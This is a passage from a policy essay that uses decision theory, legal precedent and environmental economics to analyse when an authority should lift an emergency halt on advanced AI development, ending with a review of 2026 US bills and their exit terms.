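Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger persists. A premature declaration would cause a loss of 100, in whatever units the authority uses, and each year of needless waiting a loss of 1. Declaring now has an expected loss of 10. Waiting a year causes a loss of 1 if the danger is over and no extra loss if it persists, since people then need the measures anyway. If a decisive answer arrives at the end of the year, the expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.9. Without the answer, the authority would face the same risky declaration after the year's wait, and declaring then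 would bring the total expected loss to 10.9. The option value is the difference between 10.9 and 0.9, which is 10.

Evidence about whether the danger is over can be worth waiting several years for. Each extra year of waiting adds 0.9 to the expected loss, so waiting is better than declaring immediately only if the evidence arrives within about 11 years. If it hasn't arrived by then, the authority has lost about as much as it would have by declaring on the first day, and it still doesn't know whether the danger is over.

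Waiting can be worthwhile even if the evidence won't be decisive. Suppose a safe world would always pass a year-long study, but the study would expose the danger in only one out of ten dangerous worlds. Waiting for the study and declaring only after a pass has an expected loss of 0.9 from the delay and 9 from the remaining risk. The total of 9.9 is slightly less than the 10 from declaring immediately, so even this weak study is barely worth a year's delay.

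An authority should still sometimes take an irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat the lost flexibility as a kind of tax on the irreversible choice, to be weighed against its benefits. If the chance of danger in the example were 0.5 percent instead of 10 percent, the expected loss would be 0.5 from declaring and almost 1 from waiting. The authority should then declare immediately, even though it couldn't undo the decision.

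There is little evidence about how large option value usually is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much people in other countries benefit from the trees. But in a small survey at a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for cleaner water. For AI, too, the ordinary questions may matter more than option value. If one official puts the harm from a premature declaration at 100 and another puts it at 10,000, calculating option value more carefully will probably not resolve their dispute.

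### When waiting can become permanent

The example so far assumes that the authority can always stop waiting. Suppose instead that each needless year carries a chance *r* that the halt becomes locked in, and that lock-in would also be a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting a year for a decisive answer is then 0.9 × (1 + 100*r*).

| Yearly chance of lock-in | Expected cost of waiting a year | Expected cost of declaring now |
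|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 1.8 | 10 |
| 5 percent | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 9.9 | 10 |
| 12 percent | 11.7 | 10 |

Declaring now becomes the better choice when *r* is just over 10 percent. At that rate, which is very high, a halt would have about a two-in-three chance of becoming permanent within ten years. Governments often keep emergency powers for decades, but a determined legislature could still end most of them. The fear of lock-in is therefore a weak reason to declare today if decisive evidence is a year away, but a much stronger one if the evidence is slow to come. At a 1 percent yearly chance of lock-in, waiting is the better choice only if the answer comes within five to six years, about half as long as before.

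These results depend on what counts as a loss. The table treats lock-in as harmful only if the danger is already over, but a permanent halt would also hurt people if the danger persisted today and would have ended later. If lock-in counted as a loss of 100 in both cases, declaring now would be better at any yearly chance of lock-in above 9.1 percent. But someone who thinks a permanent halt is only a tenth as bad as a catastrophe would wait even if lock-in within the year were certain, with an expected loss of 9.9.

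The example also assumes that the danger stays constant and that nothing can go wrong while the measures are in force. Safety research might reduce the danger during the year, which favours waiting, or a secret project might get closer to success. People would also still be using existing AI models while the measures were in force.

Climate economists have studied a similar conflict. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy that "work in opposite directions". A power company can't recover money it has spent on pollution controls, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. But there is also a reason to act now, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time.

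In Pindyck's basic model, the harm from pollution fluctuates unpredictably and a government chooses when to commit to cutting emissions. The less predictable the harm is, the larger it has to be before the government should commit. If the harm has no trend but varies by about 20 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent, his formula requires twice as much harm as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would. By contrast, Saphores and Carr find that governments should cut emissions immediately if uncertainty about the environment is large enough. If that uncertainty is small, irreversibility has no simple effect on the decision.

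The economist Charles Kolstad found that the answer also depends on whether the policy's costs can be recovered. As Pindyck summarises his work, if governments can recover their costs by dropping the policy, then the faster they expect to learn, the less people should pollute in the meantime. If some of the costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty could push the decision either way. An authority considering a halt therefore has to estimate how much of its cost people could never recover, as well as weigh the uncertainty about AI and the irreversibility of its harms. Another Kolstad paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. Similarly, if two restrictions on AI are equally protective, the one that officials can lift more easily is worth more.

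### Evidence that only development can provide

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the evidence would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger if only development can provide the evidence. An oil company, for example, can't be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California until it drills. But Fisher and Hanemann thought this was unusual in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

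A halt in AI development would probably let people gather only some of the evidence they need about its risks. Inspectors could count chips, and researchers could study the inner workings of existing models. But researchers may be unable to find out how a much stronger system behaves without building one, so a complete ban could prevent them from getting the evidence needed to lift it.

Even then, the authority wouldn't have to lift the halt for everyone. Fisher and Hanemann note that the right amount of development depends on how soon further development stops providing new information. If drilling one exploratory well provides as much information as drilling fifty, nobody should drill fifty. By the same logic, an authority could allow a single supervised laboratory to build a stronger system while other companies stayed under the halt. This would give that laboratory an advantage that governments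 might find hard to control, and the authority might learn little from one system about systems built in other ways.

### Deciding test by test

Evidence about AI will probably arrive gradually, so after each result the authority has to decide whether to declare the period over or look for more evidence. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed a method for military inspectors who wanted to avoid unnecessary tests. After testing each item, the inspector updates the odds that the batch is bad, accepts the batch if the odds fall below one limit, rejects it if they rise above another, and otherwise tests another item. For the same error rates, this method takes fewer tests on average than any plan that fixes the number in advance.

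For a declaration, the lower limit depends on how much another test would achieve. Suppose the authority can run one test a year, which a safe world always passes and a dangerous world fails with probability *c*. If *q* is the chance that the danger persists, *E* the whole loss from a premature declaration and *W* the cost of a needless year, the authority should stop testing and declare when

*q* < *W* / (*W* + *cE*)

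This is the usual formula for the standard of proof, except that *c* reduces *E*, because another test prevents only the errors it would catch. With the example's numbers and a test that detects the danger in half of all dangerous worlds, the authority should declare once *q* falls below about 2 percent. This takes three passes in a row, which lower *q* from 10 percent to 5.3, then 2.7, then 1.4. The expected cost of this plan is about 4, compared with 10 for declaring immediately.

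If each test catches only 10 percent of dangerous worlds, the limit rises to about 9 percent, and a single pass is enough to reach it. Weaker tests justify a less certain declaration because waiting for another one would do too little to reduce the risk, even though the world is no safer. The calculation assumes that the tests never improve. An authority that expected much better ones within a few years should wait for them, as long as the losses from waiting weren't too large.

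Wald's method also uses all the evidence gathered so far. An authority that ignored earlier evidence at each annual review, and declared the period over the first time a review went well, would eventually make a mistake almost regardless of how strict its standards were. If each review had a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring a dangerous world safe, 20 independent reviews would have a 64 percent chance of making that mistake at least once.

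Bostrom combines testing with safety research that makes the system less dangerous over time. In this version of his model, people have built a system close to superintelligence but don't know how risky it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely at first. Each time safety research has cut the risk by a fifth, developers run another test. Bostrom then calculates the best policy for responding to the results and compares it with the best fixed launch date. These are four of his eight scenarios:

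| Safety research before the system exists | Yearly progress later in the pause | Average wait: fixed date | Average wait: with tests | Risk at launch: fixed date | Risk at launch: with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 percent | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9 percent | 20.6 percent |
| None | 10 percent | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4 percent | 16.9 percent |
| 5 years at 10 percent | 10 percent | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1 percent | 11.5 percent |
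| 20 years at 5 percent | 5 percent | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4 percent | 9.6 percent |

Testing lengthens the average wait in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In two of them it slightly raises the average risk at launch, because the time saved outweighs the added danger in the model. Most of the benefit comes from treating safe and dangerous systems differently, which a fixed date can't do and the averages don't show. In the third scenario shown here, the expected wait is under five months for a system that starts with a 1 percent risk, but 5.6 years for one that starts at 99 percent.

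The gains from testing are small, at most 3.6 percent in Bostrom's measure of value. He attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He also stresses that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results. As in his other models, the risks at launch are much higher than most people would accept, so this model is better evidence for using test results to choose the date than for any particular date.

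### Waiting that makes AI safer

Researchers can also use the wait to reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator wants to keep three companies' combined hazard below about 4.9 percent a month, with no new level of capability arriving more than a year late.

One way to keep both promises is for the laboratory to spend a year putting all its computing power into safety research and building no stronger models. It then follows its original development path, a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. By the end, researchers have learned enough to cut the hazard of the strongest model by a factor of about 114. The chance of catastrophe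 over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

The 8 percent is based on safety research being only 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's central case, so it already allows for some shortfall. But both the central case and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's guesses. If productivity were below 0.57 times the central figure, no policy could keep both promises. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules, that computing power keeps doubling every six months, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything.

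The most questionable assumption may be that what researchers learn from early models protects people equally well from later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped working as models became more capable, the same policy would need safety research to be more productive than in the central case. The policy would also be unpopular, since customers would get no computing power for 30 months. Gan puts their loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator had good evidence that safety research was as productive as in the central case, the cheapest version of the policy would start with 7.5 months of safety research instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

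A pause can also make people less safe. Gan calculates the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of pause as roughly

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the share of future hazard that a month of research removes, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard from models already in use. At the start of his 18-month takeoff, a month of pause with the usual amount of safety research removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The benefit shrinks as the models in use become more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead. After month 15.9, a pause adds more hazard than it removes. If nobody learns anything, *m* is zero and a pause adds hazard whenever it begins. This agrees with Fisher's conclusion that delay is worth nothing without learning, and it adds that delay can be harmful if the existing models are dangerous enough.

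### A limit that rises with the evidence

An authority can choose a policy between a complete halt and no restrictions. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. They call it an adaptive speed limit because the cap depends on what the regulator has learned so far. In their model, the technology is either good or bad, and people find out which partly by using it and partly by letting time pass. Using it is risky because nobody can reverse the scaling, while waiting delays any benefits.

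The company may know more than the regulator, but it may also care less about the harm because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains or bears too little of the harm itself. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or how it learns, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result. They prove that the regulator should work out how quickly it would scale up the technology using only its own information, and cap the company at that pace. The regulator should let the company go slower, because a company that has more to gain from success than society does, or less to lose from failure, would hold back only for a reason that should also worry society.

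In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the best rule combines a tax on risky research with a strict quota on experiments. The proof requires the quota because, without it, a company might always stay just optimistic enough to continue when society would want it to stop, and there would be no limit to how badly things could turn out.

Their other result is about whether the regulator would keep to its plan. A regulator may later see good reason to abandon a rule it adopts today, and a company that expects this will act accordingly. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. A regulator that promised to keep a halt for exactly ten years would have reason to break that promise if strong evidence of safety arrived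 after three.

This is a good argument for raising limits gradually instead of lifting a complete halt all at once. Gradual increases would also make any single declaration less important, because the authority would have to be sure only about the next step. But the model has one company and no rivals, and assumes perfect enforcement. Its regulator has no reason to abandon the plan as long as it pursues society's interests, but a real regulator might abandon it under pressure from companies or voters. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think the 2023 public call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

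### Declarations that an authority can revoke

A mistaken declaration is likely to do less harm if the authority can restore its measures afterward, so the standard of proof should be lower. How much lower depends on how quickly the authority can act. Suppose the hazard rate is 5 percent a month if the danger persists, a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and restoring the measures is a loss of 5 in wasted investment and lost credibility. The alternative is still to wait a year for a decisive answer, which is a loss of 1 if the danger is over.

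| Time until the measures work again | Expected loss if the danger persists | Standard of proof | Yearly chance of lock-in that would justify declaring now, at a 10 percent chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 99.0 percent | 10.1 percent |
| 18 months | 61 | 98.4 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 6 months | 30 | 96.7 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 2 months | 14 | 93.4 percent | 0.6 percent |

Being able to reverse a declaration lowers the standard of proof less than one might expect. Even an authority that could restore everything within two months should be more than 93 percent sure before declaring, because a short wait would bring a decisive answer. The risk of lock-in has a larger effect. Only an implausibly high chance of lock-in justifies declaring now if the declaration is irrevocable, but a chance of about 1 in 180 a year is enough if the authority can undo it in two months. Someone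 who fears a permanent halt should therefore work to make declarations revocable, since that makes an early declaration much easier to defend.

A formal power to restore the measures may not work in practice, however. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on whether an action's effects would fade if people stopped causing them, and on whether people could undo them if they tried. The effects of lifting a halt might neither fade nor be undone, since stronger models and any stolen copies would remain, and after a large overhang officials might have no time to act.

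Gan's formula suggests that revoking the declaration late could increase the risk. If the authority discovered its mistake in the last two months of his takeoff, a new pause would leave people exposed to very dangerous models for longer, and the usual amount of safety research wouldn't make up for it. The authority could still legally restore its measures, but it would also have to withdraw the models already in use to avoid increasing the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem only because their model assumes that nobody can undo what the company has already done. Their cap can therefore stop rising when bad news arrives, but it never comes down.

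An authority could rehearse restoring the halt to find out how revocable its declaration would be. Before lifting the halt, it could give several data centres an unannounced order to shut down and time how long they took. If restoring the measures would take nine months, and a laboratory could build an uncontrollable system in six, the authority should require as much evidence as it would for an irrevocable declaration. It would need to update this comparison, because laboratories might get faster and inspectors might move to other jobs.

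A halt can also be less reversible than it looks. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that "irreversible" is poorly defined, since time moves only forwards and any loss is permanent in some sense. Lifting a halt would not bring back patients who died while it lasted. The OECD notes that a replanted forest may look like the one that was cleared, but its ecology will be different. An AI industry that restarted after 30 years would likewise be different, and perhaps based in other countries.

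Waiting can even eliminate the option it was meant to protect. Bostrom warns that a halt might last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware. If it does, the authority will no longer control who builds one, regardless of what it has learned in the meantime.

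## Who should have to prove what

The evidence about AI may still be inconclusive after years of waiting. Whether the emergency measures continue will then depend on rules written earlier. Those rules have to settle three things, which people tend to discuss as a single question about the burden of proof. The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and the side that carries it loses if it produces too little. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. The default is what happens to the measures if nobody proves anything or the people in charge never reach a decision.

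### Two patients

American courts treat the burden of proof and the standard of proof separately when they decide whether to confine people who may be dangerous. A state that wants to commit a mentally ill person to hospital indefinitely must prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard the Supreme Court set in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), or the person goes free. Federal law reverses the burden for someone whom a jury has acquitted of a violent crime on grounds of insanity. He stays in hospital unless he shows, by the same standard, that releasing him would not create a substantial risk to others. If psychiatrists think an ordinary patient and an acquitted one are equally likely to hurt someone, but the evidence is too weak to meet the standard either way, the court must release the ordinary patient and keep the acquitted one.

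A halt on AI is more like these cases than like a criminal trial, because it restrains people for what might happen rather than for anything they have done.

*Burden of Proof* (2012), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is mostly about how much evidence courts should require before holding someone liable, rather than which side must provide it. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones that look similar. Kaplow finds that the best requirement depends on this tradeoff, and that there is no particular reason to expect the familiar "more likely than not" rule to get it right.

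His approach accounts for how the standard affects the amount of evidence people collect, whereas the threshold formula takes the evidence as given. Suppose resuming work would be worth $10 billion to a laboratory, and the research needed to demonstrate safety costs $1 billion. The laboratory will pay for the research if it has more than a 10 percent chance of convincing the authority. If a strict standard cuts that chance to 2 percent, the laboratory will do better to spend its money on lobbying.

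Courts often put the burden of proof on whichever side can get the evidence more easily. That rule doesn't settle who should bear the burden for AI, because no one group could show alone that the danger is over. Laboratories know most about how their own models behave, while inspectors and intelligence agencies know most about secret projects.

### A strict standard with an expiry date

Suppose the losses from lifting too early or too late mean that an authority should lift its measures only when *q*, the chance that the danger persists, is below 0.1 percent. A law could continue the measures until someone shows that *q* is that low, or it could end them every December unless someone shows that *q* is higher than that. Both laws use the same strict standard for lifting. Under the second, supporters of the measures have the burden of proof, but it is light because they only have to show that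 the chance of danger is above 1 in 1,000.

| Rule | Nobody presents evidence | Evidence puts *q* at 2 percent | Evidence puts *q* at 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless someone shows *q* is below 0.1 percent | Continue | Continue | End |
| Expire unless someone shows *q* is above 0.1 percent | End | Continue | End |
| Expire unless someone shows *q* is above 50 percent | End | End | End |

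Legislators might treat a vote on renewal as a vote on whether AI is probably dangerous, and so apply the 50 percent rule without noticing. The law could guard against this by stating the required probability in the question they vote on.

The default matters only when nobody decides, so the expected loss from it depends on how often that happens. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of deadlock each year, a premature declaration causes a loss of 100, and a needless year of measures causes a loss of 1. If *q*, the probability that the acute risk period is not over, is 10 percent, letting measures expire by default has an expected yearly loss of 0.5, compared with 0.045 for continuing them. If *q* is 0.5 percent, expiry is better, with a loss of 0.025 compared with about 0.05. The two are equal when *q* is about 1 percent. A law could therefore reasonably continue measures by default in the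 early years and let them expire by default later, once the evidence has improved.

This assumes that deadlock is equally likely under both rules. It probably isn't, because whoever benefits from the default has a reason to stall. Officials who like their powers can avoid scheduling a vote if the powers continue without one, and companies can try to delay a renewal if the limits would then expire.

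### Proof of safety before lifting

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared in October 2025 and has more than 70,000 signatures, is the best-known demand for proof before a ban is lifted. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

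The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the companies asking to resume development has two premises. The first is that a premature declaration could kill everyone, whereas people could recover from most overdue ones. The second is that these companies have the most to gain, so they have both the money to gather evidence and a motive to exaggerate it. If both premises are true, the restrictions should stay until the companies convince everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that governments already demand strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent risk of extinction.

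Under the statement's wording, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so discovering a safe method wouldn't be enough if careless companies could ignore it. Public buy-in is separate from safety. Voters might accept that superintelligence is safe and still not want it, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. They would be entitled to ban it for that reason, but the ban would be an ordinary law rather than an emergency measure.

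The draft agreement suggests several conditions for ending its halt but leaves the details open. Researchers would need a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They would also have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and a globally monitored project to carry out the development. Leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. If each of the four main conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of being met by a certain date, the chance of meeting all four would be 41 percent. Requiring the other three as well, with the same independent odds, would lower it to 21 percent. Unemployment is a serious problem but not an irrecoverable catastrophe, and a halt that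 continued only because of it would have lasted too long.

A consensus may also never come. Suppose that 85 of 100 experts put *q* at 0.05 percent and the other 15 put it at 5 percent. The median estimate is 0.05 percent, which meets a 0.1 percent threshold, but the average is about 0.8 percent, which doesn't. If the authority uses the average, 15 experts can block a declaration that 85 support. This can be fair, because if nobody can tell which experts are right, a 15 percent chance that the pessimists are right is a good reason to wait. It becomes unfair if the 15 would give the same answer whatever the evidence, or if someone chose them because they would. An authority should decide who the experts are, and how to combine their estimates, before it knows what they think.

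Governments can block the end of a halt too. In MIRI's summary of the agreement, the United States and China run the halt through a council that acts unanimously, so either could block a fundamental change indefinitely. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a related treaty with more members and unlimited duration. An amendment would need the support of a third of the members to be formally considered, and a single objection would then defeat it. But a majority of a 15-member council could raise the limits on training runs, so it could relax the halt gradually even if the prohibition itself stayed in force.

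A government that thought the danger was over could leave this treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. The rule is meant to stop a government that leaves from resuming development alone, and it would do so even if the halt had lasted too long.

Sometimes a government would have to consider lifting the halt even though nobody could meet the burden of proof. The draft agreement acknowledges that leaders might have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. A rule that keeps the measures in place until someone proves safety gives the wrong answer if the measures have stopped working. An authority would then have to compare the danger with and without them, even though it might be high either way.

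### When both choices could be catastrophic

The demand for proof of safety is close to the precautionary principle in environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, which holds that governments shouldn't delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

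Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. If a government must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it can't allow a new drug that could have side effects, and it can't ban the drug either, because patients might die without it. He thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Lifting a halt on AI could lead to extinction, but keeping it could leave people without AI's help against an engineered pandemic, or the halt could become permanent. Sunstein doesn't reject all precaution, and he favours particular care about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But that doesn't settle whether to lift the halt if both choices risk such a catastrophe.

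In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that anyone who uses the principle has to specify how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. He also requires consistency, meaning that nobody may use a version of the principle to justify a precaution that it would forbid. A version that rules out anything with a conceivable path to extinction fails this test, because it rules out both lifting the halt and keeping it. A version that demands better evidence of danger may rule out only one of them.

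Suppose the precautionary principle forbids any choice with at least a 1 percent chance of something as bad as extinction. If *q*, the chance that the world is dangerous, is 10 percent, and lifting the halt in a dangerous world would lead to extinction 30 percent of the time, lifting has a 3 percent risk. Waiting another year might have a risk of 0.1 percent, mostly from the chance that the halt becomes permanent. The principle therefore forbids lifting and allows waiting. It would allow lifting once *q* fell below 3.3 percent. An authority that simply compared the two risks would keep waiting until *q* was about 0.3 percent, so between those figures the precautionary principle is less cautious than an ordinary comparison.

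Steel's reply shows that the principle doesn't have to be self-defeating, but someone still has to choose what evidence it requires, and that choice largely determines what the principle recommends. Steel also argues that governments have often responded too late to serious environmental problems and have rarely overreacted. This is a reason to impose restrictions early, but a weaker reason to keep them, since the record of emergency powers suggests that governments are also late to end emergency measures.

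### Renewal or expiry

People who worry about permanent emergencies would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to prolong one. In their view, only the danger justifies exceptional powers, so officials lose their claim to those powers when the danger ends. They also think officials rarely give up such powers unprompted, and the many renewals under the National Emergencies Act support this view. Officials hold the inspection reports and the secret intelligence, so they can show that a danger persists more easily than outsiders can show that it doesn't. On these premises, the powers should lapse unless officials keep making the case for them.

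*Fact Sheet*, from the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, describes reforms along these lines. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill in the Congress that ended in January 2025, a national emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and Congress would have to approve each yearly renewal after that. The president would have to explain why the emergency was necessary, what he planned to do, and how long he expected it to last. Either house could end an emergency by withholding its approval, so Congress would not need to override a veto.

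Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule for terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would take 60 percent of the votes, the next two months would take 70 percent, and every extension after that would take 80 percent. A government with ordinary support could respond quickly to an attack, but within about a year it would need most of the opposition to agree to continue the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for later ones.

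Ackerman's rising majorities suit a danger that fades within months. The danger from AI may last for decades and grow as computing power becomes cheaper, but his rule would make a halt harder to renew over time, regardless of the evidence. At 80 percent, a fifth of the legislature plus one member could end a halt that everyone else considered essential. The draft treaties have the opposite problem, because one government could prolong a halt after all the others had decided it was pointless.

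Frequent votes also give a measure more chances to lapse by accident. If each renewal had an independent 99 percent chance of passing, a measure that needed one every two months would have only a 55 percent chance of lasting ten years. With yearly renewals, the chance would be 90 percent. Real votes aren't independent, since most members vote the same way each time, but legislatures sometimes let things lapse that most members want to keep. Disagreement in Congress over spending shut down much of the US government for 43 days in late 2025. An expiry date can even lead to more use of emergency powers. When the export-control law lapsed, presidents declared emergencies to replace it.

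If the emergency measures lapsed because legislators were deadlocked, the result would be catastrophic only if the lapse lasted long enough for the danger to return. If the monthly risk rose steadily from zero to 4 percent over 18 months, a one-month lapse would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and a three-month lapse about 1 percentage point. After a long halt with a large overhang, the danger might return within a few weeks. Legislators could reduce this risk by adding one automatic 60-day extension, during which they would have to vote. They could also pass a permanent licensing law, so that companies would still need permission to train their largest models if a ban expired.

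### Different burdens for different powers

The two positions so far apply the same burden of proof to all the emergency measures. A third would keep technical limits, such as caps on training runs, until someone proves that lifting them is safe, but let powers over people, such as searches and surveillance, expire unless officials justify them again.

The main premise is that the harm from ending a measure too early or too late depends on the measure. If a government lifts a training limit too early, a laboratory may build a dangerous system that nobody can recall, whereas keeping the limit too long mostly delays benefits. If the government gives up a surveillance power too early, it can usually restore the power by passing a law, but keeping the power too long can help it stay in office. The threshold formula therefore gives a strict standard for lifting the training limit and a looser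 one for ending the surveillance. The argument also assumes that officials can separate the two kinds of measure without making either useless.

That premise is doubtful. The draft agreement restricts research as well as computing power because, by its estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². If the research restrictions lapsed and progress continued at that rate, in a little over four years a run too small to be monitored could match what the smallest banned run could do at the start. Under the agreement, enforcing the research restrictions means monitoring the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the necessary skills, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

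These figures also suggest that a short gap in the research restrictions would weaken the technical limits without making them useless. At the average rate, six months without restrictions would reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs by a factor of about 1.7. But some discoveries have a much larger effect than the average. The agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Officials also couldn't take back a discovery published during the gap. The safest division may be to keep the chip limits and a narrow ban on the most dangerous research, and let every wider power to monitor researchers expire.

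*If Anyone Builds It* proposes a treaty that divides the burden of proof. Anyone who trained a system above the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so any doubt would count against the developer. But a government would need credible evidence before it attacked another country's data centres. It would also have to publish the conditions under which it would stop, and stop once international inspectors certified that the dangerous work had ended. The treaty has no expiry date, but if the head of its agency tightened the limits in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

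The draft agreement acknowledges that governments could misuse the powers it gives them to monitor training and track researchers, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a reason to accept the powers while the halt is needed, but it doesn't show that governments should keep all of them by default. The agreement suggests narrow authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards, and expiry dates would complement them.

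### When the restrictions in the 2026 bills would end

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) on 25 March. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause in advanced AI development. The moratorium, the ban and the pause would all continue if nobody acted to end them.

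| Restriction | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Moratorium on data centres | Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of them expressly ends the moratorium |
| Pause in advanced AI development | A new federal department is running and has set safety rules |
| Ban on superintelligence | No condition stated |

Sanders's data centre bill has the most detailed exit terms, but most of them have little to do with acute risk. It requires laws under which the government approves AI products before their release, which could reduce the danger. The laws must also prevent job losses, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs and don't raise anyone's electricity bill. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on matters such as water use, noise and wages, none of which would help anyone judge whether AI had become safe.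 A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. Their main effect would be political, giving opponents of repeal a list of unmet conditions to cite.

The pause in the other bill has a clearer end. Sanders and Casar say in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, that the pause would last until the new regulator was working and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and win approval before releasing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The burden would therefore stay on developers after the pause ended. But the regulator and its rules could be in place, ending the pause, long before the danger had passed. A president could also shorten the pause by hurrying the rules or prolong it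 by leaving the regulator without staff.

The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some of the bill's supporters have a more limited aim. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) endorsed a ban as a good change "for the foreseeable future". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

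The permanent part could also reach much further than its name suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research. If courts read the bill that way, many of the systems covered by the pause would still be illegal after it ended. A developer might be able to make a system legal again by removing the trait under the new department's supervision, but it would have to show that the trait was gone, and the difficulty of testing AI suggests that this is much harder than showing that a system has a trait.

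Casar now also wants a narrower law against AI that designs and builds better AI. In the November interview that Reason cites, he said such development shouldn't go ahead unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". This condition is about the danger itself, unlike the exit terms in the two bills. To turn it into law, Congress would have to decide who judges whether people have enough control, how sure those judging must be, and whether the ban continues if they can't agree.
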